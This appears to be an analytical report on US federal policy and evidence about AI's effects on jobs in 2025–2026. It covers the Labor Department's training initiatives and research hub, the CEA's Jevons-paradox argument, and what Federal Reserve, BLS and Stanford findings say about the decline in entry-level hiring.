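The new administration set out its approach in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* (Sonderling, 2025) describes two aims for the Labor Department's part. One is to teach people AI skills, study AI's effects on the labor market and test faster ways to retrain workers. The other is to supply enough skilled workers to build and run AI infrastructure, through technical education and apprenticeships. Keith Sonderling, then deputy secretary of labor, became acting secretary in April 2026.

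The government has acted fastest on the advice about training. In February 2026 the Department of Labor published an AI Literacy Framework, which describes the basic skills people need to use generative AI and judge its output. Ochs and Zagger (2026), in *New DOL Guidance Encourages Employer 'AI Literacy' Training*, say the framework encourages employers to give all their staff hands-on training and to teach human skills that complement AI. In April the department opened a website to help organizations add AI skills to registered apprenticeships. The department also signed an agreement with the National Science Foundation to expand access to AI training across the states.

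This guidance is voluntary for employers, as the 2024 principles were. Basic AI literacy is also a portable skill, and by the CEA's reasoning employers have too little incentive to pay for such skills. Apprenticeships address that problem better than general encouragement does, and both administrations supported them.

### The research hub

The Action Plan also told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The hub is supposed to work with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to publish regular analyses and plan for several possible levels of AI impact. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) supports the hub because, without better information, the government could be unprepared for large job losses, or a shortage of skilled people could slow the adoption of AI.

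The hub missed the January 2026 opening that Sonderling had expected in November 2025. In late April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said only that it would open in "the coming months," according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The hub's official page, the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub*, now lists 41 founding partners but no findings, and still describes the hub's work in the future tense. In July 2026 two senators, one from each party, were still asking for better data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

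The hub could be valuable if its partners deliver what they have promised. They include Indeed and LinkedIn, which can see changes in job advertisements well before they appear in official statistics, and large employers such as Walmart. FedScoop quotes Stockton as saying that many companies had never shared such data with the government. But several partners, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, sell AI and have an interest in what the data show. Stockton called labor unions important to the project, but none of the 41 partners is a union. Outside researchers will have more reason to trust the results if the hub explains how it chose its data and lets others check them.

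Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to assist workers now. This argument is most convincing for unemployment insurance, which is useful whatever causes a layoff. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted measures over sweeping ones because the effects will be uneven, but targeting requires data on who is affected.

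### Two views of the main problem

Biden's officials were mainly concerned with how employers would use AI and whether workers would share in the gains. Su wrote that the outcome depended largely on people's decisions, and the department wanted workers to have a say in them. In Sonderling's view, the main challenge would "likely not be job loss, but rather the speed of the change itself." On that view, the government's job is to help people learn new skills quickly and to prevent worker shortages that could hold back American AI.

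Sonderling gave no evidence for ranking the speed of change above job loss, and the two are hard to separate. When employers' needs change faster than workers can retrain, some workers lose their jobs. A policy based on training is reasonable if most workers can adapt in time. If they can't, they will need income while they look for work, which is why the CEA began with unemployment insurance. A course in AI skills would also do little for the store's employees if the software kept changing their shifts every afternoon.

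## What have the Trump administration's economists said, and do federal data agree?

When the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) returned to AI in January 2026, its main interest had moved from workers to growth. Most of its paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) is about which countries lead in AI and whether their economies could pull away from the rest, as the first industrial nations did, and less than two pages are about employment.

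In those pages the CEA called the evidence mixed and cited three studies. Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found falling employment among early-career workers in exposed jobs such as coding and customer service. Yale's Budget Lab found no correlation between AI exposure and unemployment. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment fell in sectors where AI can directly replace people, but that exposure raised employment in other sectors that rely on tasks AI can do. The CEA added that unemployment was just 4.4 percent in December 2025.

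### The Jevons argument

The CEA's main reason for optimism was Jevons' paradox. When people use a resource more efficiently, they sometimes use more of it in total. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when more efficient use of coal was raising demand for it. The CEA applied the idea to labor. If AI lets each worker produce more, each product needs less work, but lower prices may attract so many customers that employers need more workers overall.

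Suppose 100 bookkeepers serve 1,000 small businesses, 10 each, and AI lets each bookkeeper handle 20. If the number of clients stays the same, employers need only 50 bookkeepers. If fees halve and the number of clients rises to 1,500, they need 75. At 2,000 clients all 100 keep their jobs, and at 2,500 there is work for 125. Employment rises only if sales grow by a larger factor than output per worker.

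The CEA listed three conditions for this to work. AI must make workers much more productive, the savings must reach customers as lower prices, and demand must then grow faster than the labor needed per unit shrinks. If prices fall as fast as labor costs, a 1 percent price cut has to raise sales by more than 1 percent (a price elasticity of demand above 1). If firms keep some of the savings as profit or spend them on AI subscriptions, demand has to respond even more strongly to price cuts. Bookkeepers whose fees fell by only 30 percent would still need twice as many clients.

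The CEA gave examples from irrigation, lighting and road building, but its only example about jobs was radiology. People once expected AI to replace radiologists, but their employment is now historically high. The CEA also reported that agriculture's share of US employment fell from 43 percent in 1860 to 1.2 percent in 2015. Farmers became vastly more productive, but people did not want enough extra food to keep them all employed. The CEA used these figures to show that new occupations replace old ones, which is true over those 155 years, but they also show that making a product cheaper doesn't necessarily save the jobs of the people who make it. Whether bookkeeping follows radiology or farming depends on how much demand grows when prices fall, and the CEA did not estimate that for any occupation exposed to AI.

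### The case the CEA set aside

The argument also assumes that people still do part of the work. If AI could look after clients by itself, the number of clients could rise tenfold without creating any bookkeeping jobs. The CEA acknowledged that AI's effects might differ from the historical pattern if it could work as independently as people do, or if it raised productivity without creating new demand for labor.

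But it largely left out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every intellectual task a person can. It collected estimates that AI would raise GDP by about 1 to 45 percent, all of which assume that AI replaces people only in part. The exception in its table is a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do everything and the economy grows by 45 percent a year.

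In early 2026 the CEA wrote that AI agents could not yet carry out substantial projects alone or fully replace even a remote executive assistant. It also reported that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months for six years. If that trend continued, the agents' limits would not be grounds for reassurance for long.

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), chapter 5 of the *Economic Report* published in April, repeats the passages on jobs and on agents almost word for word, including the December unemployment rate. The White House economists also proposed tracking AI's influence on the economy through indicators of productivity, investment, AI model performance, and adoption, none of which measures what happens to workers.

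### The forecast and Hassett's statements

The final chapter of the same *Economic Report*, *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead*, reports that employers added an average of 10,000 jobs a month in 2025, down from 122,000 in 2024. The White House economists attributed much of the slowdown to a smaller supply of workers, because net immigration had plunged and baby boomers were retiring. They estimated that the economy needed only about 16,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady in late 2025, down from 170,000 two years earlier. They also noted that employers had fewer vacancies per unemployed person, but they did not discuss AI as a cause.

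The administration's forecasters expected output per hour to grow by 2.9 percent a year through 2036, well above the 2.1 percent average of 1953 to 2019, and gave AI as one of the reasons. They also expected unemployment to fall to 3.7 percent and stay there. The administration considers that rate compatible with stable inflation, and the forecasters assumed the economy would settle there. They did not derive it from an analysis of AI, so it is not a prediction that AI will displace few people for long.

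Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested on CNBC in November 2025 that AI was making workers so productive that firms might not need to hire new college graduates. In May 2026 he said that the data showed no job losses from AI. Both statements could be true, since a firm can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave.

On December 4, 2026, the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Hassett blamed a shortage of workers. He called the labor market "really, really hot" and said there were almost a million more job openings than unemployed people (transcript in Christopher, *Kevin Hassett Riffs On Disastrous Jobs Report 12-04-2026*, 2026).

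Some private economists agreed with him. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one who argued that most people who want work already have it. But Rainey notes that unemployment fell only because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly pay had risen by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, and employers who badly need workers usually have to raise pay faster than prices.

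### What the Federal Reserve and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found

Four Federal Reserve Board economists wrote the broadest federal review of the evidence, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judged the effects on the labor market so far to be small and somewhat mixed, with some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They thought most of the transition was probably still to come. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, so the review does not cover the weak hiring that autumn.

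Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, so total employment would probably have changed little whether AI mainly replaces workers or mainly helps them. Carollo and colleagues also traced the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI, so the national figures do not yet show the large gain in output per worker that the Jevons argument assumes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) looks further ahead in *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August. It expects the economy to add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. That is growth of 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade. The table shows some of its projections beside the CEA's 2024 results.

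| Occupational group | CEA's 2024 measure | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office and administrative support | Nearly half potentially vulnerable | −4.0% |
| Transportation and material moving | Vulnerable workers especially common | +4.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 90% highly exposed, 4% potentially vulnerable | +6.8% |
| All occupations | 10% potentially vulnerable | +3.5% |

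Clerks and engineers fit the CEA's theory. Computer and mathematical occupations, which are projected to grow 7.3 percent, also fit if software counts as exposed but difficult work. Transportation does not fit. The BLS expects online shopping to keep creating delivery and warehouse jobs, which suggests that demand can outweigh exposure.

These projections are not outcomes, so they give the 2024 measure only modest support. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics presentation on generative AI, the bureau starts from historical trends and used published exposure scores to pick out the occupations that AI was most likely to affect. Clerical employment was weak long before ChatGPT, and the exposure scores rest on the same kind of reasoning as the CEA's. The bureau also describes the expected effect of generative AI on computer occupations as mixed, a less certain outlook for programmers than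 the 7.3 percent suggests. In *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, the bureau includes customer service representatives, procurement clerks and legal secretaries among the jobs it had already expected to decline.

AI is also projected to create jobs, though not many directly. The industry that includes data centers should grow by 25.1 percent, but add only 120,400 jobs, about 2 percent of the national increase. Utilities, the fastest-growing sector partly because of AI's demand for electricity, should add 58,800. Health care and social assistance should add 2.2 million, mostly because the population is aging and chronic illness is becoming more common.

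Alongside the projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its exposure measure, which it built from five outside sources and which sorts 831 occupations into four categories. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the bureau warns that the categories do not estimate how many workers AI will replace and do not separate automation from augmentation. The CEA had tried to separate the two in 2024.

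The categories have two other weaknesses as a guide to jobs in late 2026. The sources based on what AI could do in theory assume it is no more capable than it was in mid-2023. All five sources also treat a job as a bundle of independent tasks, so they cannot account for a case like the school bus driver's, where one duty might save the job.

### Young workers and slower hiring

The best evidence of harm comes from outside the government. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from a large payroll company for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the August 2025 study that the CEA cited. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, even after they allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly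 used AI to automate tasks.

This raises a problem for the CEA's 2024 measure, with which the CEA found that workers under 25 were the least exposed age group and that vulnerability rose with age. The CEA counted how many people of each age worked in vulnerable occupations, and its method gives a 23-year-old programmer the same score as a 50-year-old one. If employers use AI in place of beginners and keep their experienced staff, a score for the whole occupation won't show that beginners are at greater risk.

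A November 2026 report describes a similar pattern on a larger scale. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped found after serving as commerce secretary, estimated that the economy had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers attributed the gap to employers not hiring people rather than to layoffs. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed.

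The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The fall in actual employment is more certain. White-collar jobs have declined by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million, so a general slowdown cannot explain the decline. But April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms could have reorganized around AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Those would also affect beginners first, because a firm that wants to save money can stop recruiting more easily than it can dismiss people. The comparison between industries is better evidence that AI plays a part.

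### Does difficulty still protect a job?

A direct test of the 2024 measure would compare employment in potentially vulnerable occupations with employment in exposed occupations that have high performance requirements. The White House economists did not run this test in their 2026 chapter, which does not use the 2024 measure. The indirect evidence is mixed. Clerical work has the worse outlook in the projections, as the CEA would have predicted. But the Stanford economists found employment losses among beginners in coding, which is demanding work, as well as in customer service.

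The theory behind the measure has held up less well than its list of occupations. The CEA assumed that difficult work costs more to automate. But the White House itself reported in April 2026 that the price of having AI process a given amount of text was falling by a factor of at least 9 a year, and by as much as 900 for some models. At that rate, a task that is too expensive to automate one year may be cheap to automate the next.

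Difficulty is also less of a technical barrier to AI doing a task than it was. As an example of AI speeding up research, Carollo and colleagues cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, work that few people could do any part of. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

Jason Furman, who chaired the CEA under President Obama, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the CEA's staff of 35 did when he ran it. He offers almost no data and says that many friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of the claim. The estimate covers only reproducing the CEA's past work, and he considers what it should do in future a different and more important question. Still, he knows the work well, and it is highly skilled. He worries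 in particular about the people who learn by doing it. He refers to the Stanford group's August 2026 update when he writes of difficult issues in "certain pockets of the labor market."

On present evidence, experience seems to protect workers from AI better than doing difficult work does. An experienced worker often decides what needs doing, checks the result and takes responsibility for it, and O*NET's difficulty ratings capture little of that. The protection may be temporary. If firms adjust to AI by hiring fewer people, their current workers will look safe at first, whatever AI can do.

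### Why federal data struggle to answer

Equitable Growth concludes that federal data cannot yet establish whether AI is changing the labor market, because they are fragmented, often late and hard to link. The unemployment rate, which the CEA and the White House both cited, is particularly poor at detecting slower hiring. It counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have recently looked for it or are waiting to return from a layoff. Graduates who stop looking and go back to school are therefore left out, and those who take a job in a café count as employed.

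The main monthly figures also lack the necessary detail. The survey of employers counts jobs by industry, so it cannot separate a bank's programmers from its tellers. The household survey records occupation, but it includes too few people to give reliable monthly figures for a group as small as programmers in their early twenties. The Stanford economists could study such groups only because a private company gave them its payroll records.

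Data on AI use are no better. The White House chapter cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 10 percent of firms were using AI to produce goods and services in September 2025. It also cites a Stanford report in which 78 percent of organizations used AI in 2024, and a count in which 45 percent of businesses had paid AI subscriptions. These sources cover different firms and kinds of use. Equitable Growth points out that federal surveys often record only whether a firm uses AI, so a company with one chatbot subscription can look the same as one that has automated a department. The answers are also not linked to records of what happened to the firm's workers. The Labor Department's planned research hub could help with this.

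Even with better records, economists would still have to separate AI's effect on jobs from the effects of other changes. In 2025, immigration fell sharply, tariffs reached their highest level in more than 50 years and the federal government cut its own workforce. Outside education and health services, the economy lost an average of 47,000 jobs a month that year, and any of these changes could account for some of the loss.
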